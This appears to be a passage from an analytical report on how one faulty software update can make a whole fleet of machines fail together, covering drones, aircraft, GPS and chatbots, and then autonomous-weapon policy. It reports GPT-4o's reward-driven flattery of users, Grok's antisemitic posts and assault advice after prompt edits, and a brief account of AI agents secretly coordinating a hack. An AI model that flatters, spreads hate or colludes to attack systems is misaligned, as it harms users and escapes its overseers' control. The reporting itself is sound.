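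Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded a system that combines video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, was more pessimistic, telling Hunder that if the internet connection goes, "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". Brovdi's account suggests a force that was badly hampered but still fighting. Brovdi was closer to the events, but also had good reason not to tell the Russians how vulnerable his units had been. Neither man gave figures for cancelled missions or casualties.

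The outage may also have been an easier test than it looks. Ukrainian officials say that Russian troops use Starlink widely on the same front, although the company does not operate in Russia. If so, both sides lost their connection at the same time. An outage that affected only Ukraine's terminals would have been more dangerous, especially if Russia had known in advance.

Starlink's resistance to jamming gave no protection here because the failure came from the supplier. Brovdi called for more varied connections, and Dmitriev wanted local communication systems that work without the internet. Ukrainian crews could improvise for a few hours because people were operating the drones, much as police dispatchers turned to pen and paper during the CrowdStrike outage.

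### US Navy drone boats

In August 2025 another global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour during a test for a possible conflict with China. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) carries the Reuters account, which is based on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter.

The Navy had already seen a milder version of the problem. In tests that April, Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling many boats and aircraft at once used so much data. The Navy's safety report also listed problems with radios and a network from two other suppliers. A test with one boat could easily have missed the Starlink problem, since the demand for data grows with the number of vehicles. Waymo's remote staff face a similar limit when many cars need help at once.

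Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, thinks the risk is worth taking because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that the department uses several resilient systems. Its network as a whole may be resilient, but whatever alternatives it had did not keep those two dozen boats working.

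In May 2025, a Navy test launch of 30 drone boats failed because of software on the military side of the connection. The boats relied on Lattice, a program made by the American defence company Anduril to control autonomous machines. They rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 am. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected and checked the software configuration immediately.

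The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports the company's reply to the press, which describes what appears to be the same episode. Anduril said that several boats had needed a tow because of a software fault, that it fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that large exercises are the right place to find such problems. That is a fair defence of testing, but the sailors had also accused the company of misguiding the military. Neither account makes clear whether the bad configuration arrived in an update or was there from the start.

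An idle boat blocks the way, as Baidu's stopped taxis did in Wuhan. In another Navy test that summer, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second one hit its side and vaulted over its deck, according to a Reuters report that Dawn published. This was not a fleet-wide failure, and different companies had built the two boats.

### F-22 fighters, February 2007

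Reaching a particular place can also trigger a latent defect across a unit. On 10 February 2007, 12 American F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Japan on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. Their navigation systems failed and their communications suffered as they crossed the International Date Line, according to The Honolulu Advertiser. Time magazine reported that the 1.7 million lines of code on board included no instructions for the crossing. The Air Force would not confirm this when FlightGlobal asked, and an official quoted in *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) called it "a minor issue". Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch* reports that navigation failed on only six of the 12 jets, but gives no reason for the difference. The whole squadron turned back, following its refuelling tankers, an older type of aircraft whose navigation still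 worked. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, rushed out a software fix, and ten of the fighters reached Japan about a week later, according to *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007). The jets met the trigger together because they were flying together, not because anyone had sent them a bad update that day. Waymo's cars similarly met a shared trigger when one after another drove into the same roadworks.

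### Failures to act and wrong attacks

All these were omission failures, in which receivers lost the signal, drone crews lost their video, boats idled and fighters turned back. None involved armed units attacking the wrong targets together after an update. The closest was a warning about Excalibur, a guided artillery shell that uses GPS to land within about 10 yards of a target 14 miles away. In its 2010 contract notice, the Air Force said the Army had suspended use of the shells because, if a receiver passed on wrong information, "the round could fall on friendly troops or civilians".

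Nobody reported a shell going astray for this reason. An Air Force spokesman later told the Associated Press that Excalibur had a different problem from the fault caused by the new ground software, but he would not say what it was. The warning is therefore evidence of what the military feared, but it does not show that the update could have misdirected a shell.

These failures took the form they did partly because of how the equipment was designed. Trimble's receivers rejected a signal they could not verify, and the Lattice boats idled when they rejected their inputs. In both cases the machine detected that something was missing or invalid. A machine that had received a valid order with the wrong target would have been harder to stop.

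The absence of a wrong attack in these cases is also weak evidence that one is unlikely. As far as anyone has reported, people were still choosing the targets, so the software had little opportunity to pick the wrong ones. Military failures are hard to count, too. The Air Force removed its contract notice and declined to say how many weapons were affected, and some details of the Navy's tests came out only because journalists obtained internal documents and videos.

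A weapon can hit the wrong target even when its equipment works. In 2001 a Navy F-18 dropped a GPS-guided bomb that landed a mile from its target, in a residential neighbourhood of Kabul, and may have killed four people. The military said that the targeting system contained the wrong coordinates, so a bomb with flawless software would have hit the same houses. If a supplier sent one list of targets to a thousand drones, the same mistake in the list could misdirect all of them.

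## Chatbots whose behaviour changed for every user at once

Drones with a bad target list would fly and report normally, so their operators might see no sign of a fault. Chatbots have already failed in a similar way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users. In July a change to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to publish antisemitic posts. In both of these commission failures, the chatbots kept answering promptly and fluently, so an alarm for crashes or lost connections would not have gone off.

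A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that composes replies using patterns learned from a huge amount of text. Developers shape the model's general tendencies instead of writing a rule for each reply. They do this through further training and through a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company attaches to every conversation. A fault can therefore be a tendency that affects only some replies, with no single reply proving that something is broken.

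The fleet in these cases consists of copies of the model on the company's own computers. People use them over the internet without installing anything, so an update changes the chatbot for everyone. ChatGPT users could not stay one version behind, an option CrowdStrike's customers had with its main program.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates such a model. Engineers first train it on examples of good answers. Then they have it answer many questions, score the answers with several "reward signals", and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

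The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI made other changes at the same time, including to how the model used memory of past conversations. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

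An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose training uses only two signals, the main one and the thumbs. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70 percent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62:

- frank: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68
- flattering: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

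The flattering answer wins only if the main signal's share falls below 62.5 percent. If an engineer makes a change that lowers the share to 66 percent, the same answer still wins. The same is true if a colleague separately makes another change of the same size. Together, the two changes lower the share to 62 percent, and the flattering answer wins by 0.652 to 0.648. Training then pushes the model towards flattery on every question like this one, although nobody decided that it should.

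The updated model complimented users and, by OpenAI's account, also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the model applauded acute psychotic episodes in one experiment.

#### The tests it passed

The update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, which cover maths, coding, chat and personality. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly dealt with people trying to misuse the model, and none of the tests required for release measured flattery.

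The A/B test was in effect the first stage of a staged rollout. OpenAI's fault was active from the start of the test, unlike the faults that Google and CrowdStrike missed, but the company counted its effects as a success. It judged the test partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had helped to cause the flattery.

Some of OpenAI's staff came closer to catching the problem. Before each release, experienced model designers talk to the new model, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

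#### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode. Some of them would not have used it during those few days, so the update reached at most that many people.

Users mocked the new replies on social media, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying users would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025). Users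 were exposed to the faulty version for about five days. The Decoder's figure of three days seems to cover the time between the end of the release and the start of the rollback.

The rollback may not have removed the flattery entirely. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI hits rewind on a ChatGPT feature after users notice strange behavior* reports that Altman had blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which suggests that the version OpenAI restored may already have been somewhat flattering. OpenAI says only that the restored version's responses were more balanced.

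OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when the metrics are good, which gives its testers' concerns more weight than they had in April.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok answers posts on the social network X when users tag it, and anyone can read its replies. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that gives the X version of Grok its instructions. The change brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use.

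xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blames three of these instructions. They directed Grok to be blunt without worrying about offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Matching the tone of a post works well enough if the post is friendly. If the thread contained extremist views, Grok echoed and reinforced them. It praised Hitler, endorsed antisemitic conspiracy theories and gave advice on how to break into one user's home and assault him, Jewish Insider reported.

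Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress in August that the company had not altered the model's training and that other services using the model were unaffected. xAI had stopped using the old instructions without deleting them, as Knight had done with its Power Peg code.

Before receiving Lim's reply, a group of House members asked why people should not conclude that the posts reflected biases in the model's training. Lim's account does not fully answer this. Even if the model was the same as the week before, three lines of text were enough to make it produce such posts, so it must already have been able to.

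Outsiders could not easily check xAI's explanation either. The company had promised in May to publish Grok's system prompts, but Willison found the line about political correctness missing from the published history. Musk had announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", and lawmakers wanted to know what the improvements were.

The change was live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm on 8 July. xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning and immediately began investigating. If so, Grok stayed online for at least three hours after the company knew about the problem. Knight had also left its faulty system connected while its staff looked for the cause. xAI's first public statement partly credited X's users with spotting the problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

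xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system that had used them and added tests before release. The episode did not prevent the Pentagon from announcing a $200 million contract for a version of Grok days later.

### How few people can change every copy

Twice earlier that year, someone had deliberately changed Grok's instructions without approval. In February, an altered prompt briefly kept Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a single employee, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

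The second change came at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May. For several hours that day, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. In its statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI did not say who made the modification or how many people were involved.

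The February case is the clearer evidence that one person could change every copy of Grok on X. The May case also shows that a rule requiring review does not help much if staff can bypass it. A prompt is ordinary text, so changing it does not require retraining the model or understanding how it works. Whoever changed Grok's prompt needed only access to it, whereas President Yoon needed commanders, soldiers and police officers to carry out his martial law order, and some of them held back.

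The signature check in the update design by Moran and colleagues would be little help here, because an insider may be an approved author.

The May change was also clumsy. Platformer argues that the replies were so irrelevant that they were bound to embarrass the company, and it expects later interventions to be more subtle. A change that slightly slanted only the answers to political questions could have lasted much longer.

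After the May episode, xAI promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July the faulty instructions took effect late in the evening, and xAI said it noticed the results the next morning.

### Subtler faults in 2026

Two episodes in 2026 did less harm than Grok's posts but took much longer to find. The companies documented them in more detail.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained one of them in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Claude Code is a tool that writes and edits software. Between 4 March and 20 April 2026 its work got worse for some users because of three separate changes:

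- On 4 March Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning the model did by default, to make it faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a feature that was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later step, so the model lost track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model's coding worse. It removed this on 20 April.

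Anthropic had reviewed and tested the changes. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff. The instruction to be brief went through weeks of internal testing without a problem, and only a broader set of tests, run later, showed a 3 percent drop. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked ordinary at first. Anthropic says users helped it find the causes by sending in specific examples.

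The other episode was a harmless verbal habit. In November 2025, after releasing its GPT-5.1 model, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 percent more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. One of the reward signals used to train the personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures.

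The habit then spread to answers to people who had never chosen the Nerdy option. OpenAI explains that it sometimes trains a model on the model's own answers, so a habit rewarded in one round of training can become stronger in later rounds. It withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training and had the same habit. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it.

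Goblin metaphors are harmless, but the same process could spread a harmful tendency. Returning to an earlier version might not be enough to remove it, because the tendency could already be in the data the company uses to train the replacement.

### Compared with a crash

| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | ChatGPT, April 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users saw | Computers that would not start | Flattery | Hateful posts | Worse coding |
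| Who noticed | Anyone with a crashed machine | Users and OpenAI, over a weekend | X users and xAI, the next day | Users, over several weeks |
| Release to first effective step | 78 minutes | About 3 days | 16 hours | 34 days |
| Release to last repair | Nearly 11 days | About 5 days | 16 hours, by switching the bot off | 47 days |

The CrowdStrike fault was obvious within minutes but took days to repair. The chatbots were quicker to fix because they ran on the companies' own computers. xAI could stop Grok from replying without touching anyone else's equipment, and OpenAI could replace its model in about a day. Most of the delay came before the companies decided that something was wrong.

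How long that took seems to depend on how offensive and public the behaviour was. Anyone on X could read Grok's posts, but ChatGPT flattered users in private conversations, so each user saw only a small part of the pattern. Some of the users ChatGPT flattered had also pressed the thumbs-up button, whereas people complain when their computers crash.

A company can create its own error signal by testing for a particular fault, as OpenAI now does for flattery, but someone has to think of the fault first. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests will miss some problems, which it will learn about only from real use.

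All of these faults began with a change that engineers could look for and undo. But copies of a model can also err together without an update. In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

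## How far the cases carry over to automated police and armies

Nobody has reported a police force or army whose armed machines all went wrong together after an update, so any forecast has to rest on the closest cases, which are failures of computers, cars, aircraft, satellite networks and chatbots. They are a useful guide only if automated police and armies share the features that made those failures large, such as identical software, fast updates and slow human supervision.

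### The cases side by side

Each failure in the table had a cause that many units shared, even if only a few of them went wrong.

| Case | What changed | Units reached | Kind of failure | Who noticed first | Exposure time | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A file of detection rules | 8.5 million machines, under 1% of those running Windows | Omission | Anyone with a crashed machine | Nearly 11 days | File withdrawn, then repairs machine by machine |
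| Knight Capital, 2012 | Trading code, missed on one server, and a reused flag | One server of eight, then all eight | Commission | Knight's staff and the exchange | 45 minutes | Orders stopped |
| Tesla, 2021 | Driver-assistance software | 11,728 cars, all in a test group | Commission | Drivers | A day or two for most cars, 20 days at most | Braking feature switched off, then new software |
| Jeep, 2025 | Software for the radio unit | 24,238 cars in the US | Omission | Drivers | A week, or over seven months | Interim remote fix |
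| Airbus, 2025 | Flight-control software | About 6,000 jets | Commission | People on one flight | A month after the first incident | Earlier version restored by hand |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Prediction of other road users | All 3,067 cars | Commission | Waymo's monitoring | About two months | New software, but violations continued |
| Baidu in Wuhan, 2026 | Unknown | Roughly a tenth of over 1,000 cars | Omission | Passengers and other drivers | Hours | Service suspended for about four months |
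| GPS receivers, 2010 | Ground-control software | About 1% of 800,000 receivers | Omission | Military users | Days to months | New receiver software |
| F-22 fighters, 2007 | Nothing; the jets crossed the Date Line | 6 to 12 of 12 jets | Omission | Pilots | About a week | Squadron turned back, then new software |
| US Navy drone boats, May 2025 | Possibly nothing; a bad software configuration | Several boats of 30 | Omission | Sailors | Overnight | Boats towed ashore |
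| Starlink, July 2025 | Software on ground computers | The whole network | Omission | Users worldwide | 2.5 hours | Service restored |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | The model's training | Every user, up to 500 million a week | Commission | Users and OpenAI | About 5 days | Earlier model restored |
| Grok, July 2025 | Written instructions | Every copy on X | Commission | X users and xAI | 16 hours | Chatbot switched off |
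| Claude Code, 2026 | A setting, a feature and an instruction | Some users | Commission | Users | 47 days | Each change reversed |

The table lists seven omission failures and seven commission failures. The even split does not show how often each kind happens, because cases like these become known through regulators, lawsuits and angry customers, and a less noticeable failure may not lead to any of these. All four military failures were omissions, but people were apparently still choosing the targets in those cases.

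How far a fault spread depended mostly on how uniform the fleet was. Waymo and SpaceX each run one system, and their faults reached all of it. Airlines and armed forces had bought different equipment over many years, so the Airbus fault affected only part of the A320 family and the GPS fault only about 1 percent of receivers. Knight does not fit this pattern, because its trouble began when one server differed from the other seven.

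People noticed almost at once when machines stopped, but repairs were slow when someone had to go to each unit. Wrong behaviour more often took longer to notice than to fix, since the supplier could usually change every unit remotely. Tesla and Knight were exceptions, because needless braking and a growing number of unwanted trades were easy to notice.

Many of the faults had no effect until something triggered them later, so testing and staged rollouts missed them. Returning to the earlier version worked for Airbus and OpenAI but spread Knight's fault to seven more servers.

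### Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, explains why a shared flaw would be worse in weapons that choose their own targets. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person approves each target and can refuse the next one if the weapon starts picking the wrong ones. An autonomous weapon doesn't wait for approval, so in the extreme case it could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type could have the same flaw, so large numbers of them might fail at once and attack civilians or their own army's troops.

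Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. This depends partly on the task and the place, so a driverless car can do less harm on a closed track than in a crowded street. It also depends on the time between the failure and the correction. In supervised operation, where a person watches and can step in, that time includes any communications delay and the time the person needs to notice the problem and decide what to do. Knight's staff were supervising their system in this sense, and it still ran for 45 minutes. If a weapon is fully autonomous, nobody can step in until it has finished.

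He assumes that the weapons work properly under most conditions, and he accepts that they may then outperform people. But he argues that complex software can interact with its surroundings in more ways than anyone can test, so such a failure is unlikely on any given day but inevitable over a long enough time. The cases support this. The Air Force tested its GPS software extensively and rehearsed the change five times, but the trouble came from a type of receiver it had not tried.

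Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) compares automated warfare with financial markets. Trading programs act so fast that they have caused "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within minutes. Scharre fears a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to each other faster than commanders can follow. Regulators have limited the damage in markets with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock if its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have nothing similar.

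Trading is a good comparison for how people lose control of automated systems, but a poorer one for how fast the errors add up. Knight's managers could see the trades building up but could not tell which system was making them. Knight made about 1,500 trades a second, whereas a drone has to fly to each target and carries only a few weapons. If 10,000 drones carried four munitions each, they could launch at most 40,000 mistaken attacks before someone reloaded them. Munitions do not limit a ground robot that stops or detains people, or software that sends officers to the wrong addresses.

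In other ways, the danger would be greater than the trading cases suggest. An exchange can cancel a trade and cut off a firm whose computers have gone wrong, but no outside authority can suspend two armies. A government could, however, build a circuit breaker into its own force, so that every unit stops if the number of arrests or shots across the fleet suddenly rises above a set level. Knight had no such limit on its faulty system. With a breaker, the whole force might sometimes stop by mistake, or because an enemy had learned how to set it off.

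### Software in past military accidents

Autonomous weapons hardly existed when Scharre wrote in 2016. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding instead studies past accidents. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries fired on their own side in Iraq, and in 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. Ding argues that software contributed to all three, although the Navy at first blamed the McCain's crew.

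Scholars have usually explained such accidents with either "normal accidents" theory, in which failures are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, or "high reliability" theory, in which careful organisations can prevent them. Ding thinks both theories start too late, because they examine what armed forces do with software once they have it. He traces the accidents back to the years when contractors were writing the software with little advice from its future users.

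His most instructive example for fleets is from the 1991 Gulf War. A Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not hurry to install it because they doubted that soldiers would leave the computer on for that long.

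The soldiers in this case died because they lacked an update. A quicker update channel might have saved them, so the CrowdStrike outage does not show that armed forces should update as rarely as possible. Ding's fourth case supports this. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force used software that its developers repeatedly improved in response to users, and he concludes that this reduced the risk of accidents.

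These accidents show that software can help to kill people even when it runs as its programmers intended. Investigators often don't count such cases as software failures, because the software met its written requirements. None of the accidents began with a faulty update that reached a whole fleet, so they do not show that one would cause a massacre. Ding also describes a false alarm in 1979, when the United States took the first steps towards retaliation after its warning computers showed a major Soviet nuclear attack. One cause was the mistaken use of data from a training tape, much like Knight's mistake with its test data in 2011.

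### How American forces get their software

American forces today only weakly resemble the fleets in the table in how they choose targets. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change, and the new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. In Scharre's terms, this would be a move from semi-autonomous to supervised operation.

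The way military software is released more closely resembles the cases. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, the armed services must run automated pipelines that test and release software changes with little handling by people. They must also connect operational testing to those pipelines, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Programmers can use AI to write code, but a person must review and approve any AI-written change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also makes reusing existing code the default, which saves money and lets more people check the same code but spreads any hidden defect to more machines.

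#### The 30-day deadline

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to arrange for the newest AI models to be in use "within 30 days of public release". The order is part of the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the same figure. The deadline covers models from AI companies, with no mention of the software that steers a drone or a missile. But Hegseth made fast delivery a main criterion for buying models and wants them in use at every level of the armed forces.

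Thirty days is less time than Anthropic took to find and reverse the changes that made Claude Code worse.

Hegseth justifies the hurry by arguing that a military with old software will lose to one that adapts faster. He wrote that the danger of moving too slowly is greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. He also listed testing and certification as possible obstacles to fast fielding, and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. The Dhahran case gives some support to his view that delay is dangerous, but the correction there was for a known fault, whereas a new AI model brings behaviour that nobody has yet seen in the field.

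#### Who approves a change

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should give the military the control that CrowdStrike's customers lacked, since a supplier could no longer send a significant change to every unit on its own. But it would also prevent a supplier from stopping a faulty fleet on its own. Tesla and xAI ended their failures quickly because each could act without asking anyone. A drone maker that discovered a deadly fault at midnight would first have to find an official who could agree to stop the fleet.

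The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Under it, developers must test changes made after a weapon's first operational trials to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how much testing is needed. The director can require extra tests of a new operating state, such as a new way of searching for targets, and a change to how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

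A change also needs a new review by three senior officials, once before development and again before use, if the algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended targets differ so much from what the officials approved that the approval no longer covers them. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Many weapons never need this review, including semi-autonomous ones and some that defend bases and ships under an operator's supervision.

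The 2023 text of the directive may not last. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that Trump's June memorandum required an update within 90 days and a review every year, the first fixed schedule the directive has had. The update was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Systems tested before release also need monitoring afterwards. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials running ten military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously once in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, so this may be settled later. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its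 ten posts by February.

The Pentagon's directive does not apply to civilian police. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the border agency, forbids its staff to arrest or search people based on AI output alone. A revised policy now lets its chief AI officer waive that ban if the exception is lawful, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The policy also encourages sharing AI models across the government, which is another way several forces could end up with the same defect.

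### What one bad update might do

A simple formula gives a sense of scale for a commission failure:

wrongful acts = units reached × wrongful acts per unit per hour × hours of exposure

This estimate extends Scharre's idea of damage potential to include the size of the fleet. Suppose a faulty update reaches 10,000 police robots and drones, and each then makes an unjustified arrest or fires an unjustified shot once in every 100 hours of work. Suppose also that the police stop every unit after 78 minutes (1.3 hours), the time CrowdStrike took to withdraw its file. The units would work 13,000 hours in that time, which gives 130 unjustified arrests or shots.

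The fleet size and the error rate are invented, and the result is proportional to each. The total would be 75 over Knight's 45 minutes and 1,600 over the 16 hours that Grok's bad instructions were live. CrowdStrike's 78 minutes is probably too short for a fault of this kind, because crashing computers are much easier to notice than robots that mostly behave normally.

In this example, each robot has a 1.3 percent chance of doing anything wrong before the fleet stops. A local commander with 50 of them would have about an even chance of seeing no wrongful acts, and one or two would look like isolated mistakes. Only someone who saw reports from the whole fleet could tell that the robots were harming 100 people an hour.

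The example's error rate of 0.01 an hour may be far too high. Waymo's school bus fault led to about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. If the cars averaged 20 mph, that is one every 60,000 hours, a rate about 600 times lower than the example's. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 units working around the clock would commit a wrongful act about once every six hours. If the fault were stopped after 78 minutes, there would probably be no wrongful acts. If nobody recognised it for two months, as at Waymo, there would be about 240 of them. A rare fault can therefore do more harm than a frequent one if it takes long enough to find.

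The risk also depends on how often a bad update gets out. Suppose a supplier sends 10 updates a day, as CrowdStrike did with its rule files, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful and passing every check. The chance that no harmful update gets out in a year is 0.9999^3,650, or about 69 percent, which leaves about a 31 percent chance that at least one does. Over ten years, that chance rises to 97 percent.

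CrowdStrike sent out roughly 4,000 rule files a year and had one worldwide crash, which is compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 updates, though a single event cannot establish a rate. At that rate, the yearly chance of such a failure would be about 0.1 percent with one update a month and 31 percent with 10 a day. A staged rollout that caught nine out of ten faults would cut the 31 percent to under 4, although the cases suggest that rollouts catch far fewer when the trigger comes later.

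Together, the two examples give an average of 47 wrongful acts a year (0.365 faulty updates a year × 130 wrongful acts each). But roughly seven years in ten would have none, so a force could go several years without trouble and conclude that its safeguards worked.

### Reasons the comparison might fail

#### Mixed fleets

Armies and police forces buy equipment from many companies, and American policy partly encourages this variety. In his June memorandum, Trump called dependence on single vendors dangerous and told agencies to buy AI from several. Hegseth wants the services to build AI systems from parts that can be swapped for other companies' versions.

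Different machines can still depend on the same thing, such as Trimble's GPS receivers or the Starlink network. The Pentagon also plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach an initial working state by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A single headquarters could still buy varied software, but the arguments for standardising, such as cheaper training and drones that work together, will be easier to make.

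Even real variety in software mainly limits the harm from any single faulty update. Suppose the 10,000 units use four unrelated programs, with 2,500 units on each. A faulty update would then cause about 33 wrongful acts instead of 130. But if each of the four suppliers sends 10 updates a day, the yearly chance of at least one faulty update rises from 31 to 77 percent. The average harm stays the same but is spread over more, smaller failures. Variety is still a large improvement, because the force would keep three-quarters of its units while it dealt with the rest.

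#### Units out of contact

CrowdStrike's faulty file missed every computer that was offline for the 78 minutes it was available. In a war, jamming or distance would often keep drones out of touch with their base, so they too could miss a bad update.

The same broken connection would also block an order to stop. A drone that installed a faulty version before take-off would keep running it, in what Scharre calls fully autonomous operation. Battery life limits how long a small drone can malfunction, but a boat or a ground robot may keep going for days. Designers can program units to halt whenever they lose contact, but this risks an omission failure like the one that may have stopped Baidu's taxis in Wuhan. Units that miss an update also leave the fleet running mixed versions, as Knight's servers were.

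#### Certification

Weapons go through far more checks than office software, and under the 2023 directive testing continues after a weapon enters service. These checks would probably catch many faults that a car company or an internet firm would miss, though they might not catch a bad target list.

The directive calls for a new senior review when a weapon's "target sets" change substantially. The phrase seems to mean kinds of target, such as tanks, so a new list of coordinates or number plates within an approved kind would probably not need a review. The directive does not mention lists or settings by name. Before a weapon enters service, officials must confirm that someone is monitoring changes in its "data inputs", but this does not require testing each new list. Microsoft's certification of CrowdStrike's program had a similar gap, because it left out the rule files.

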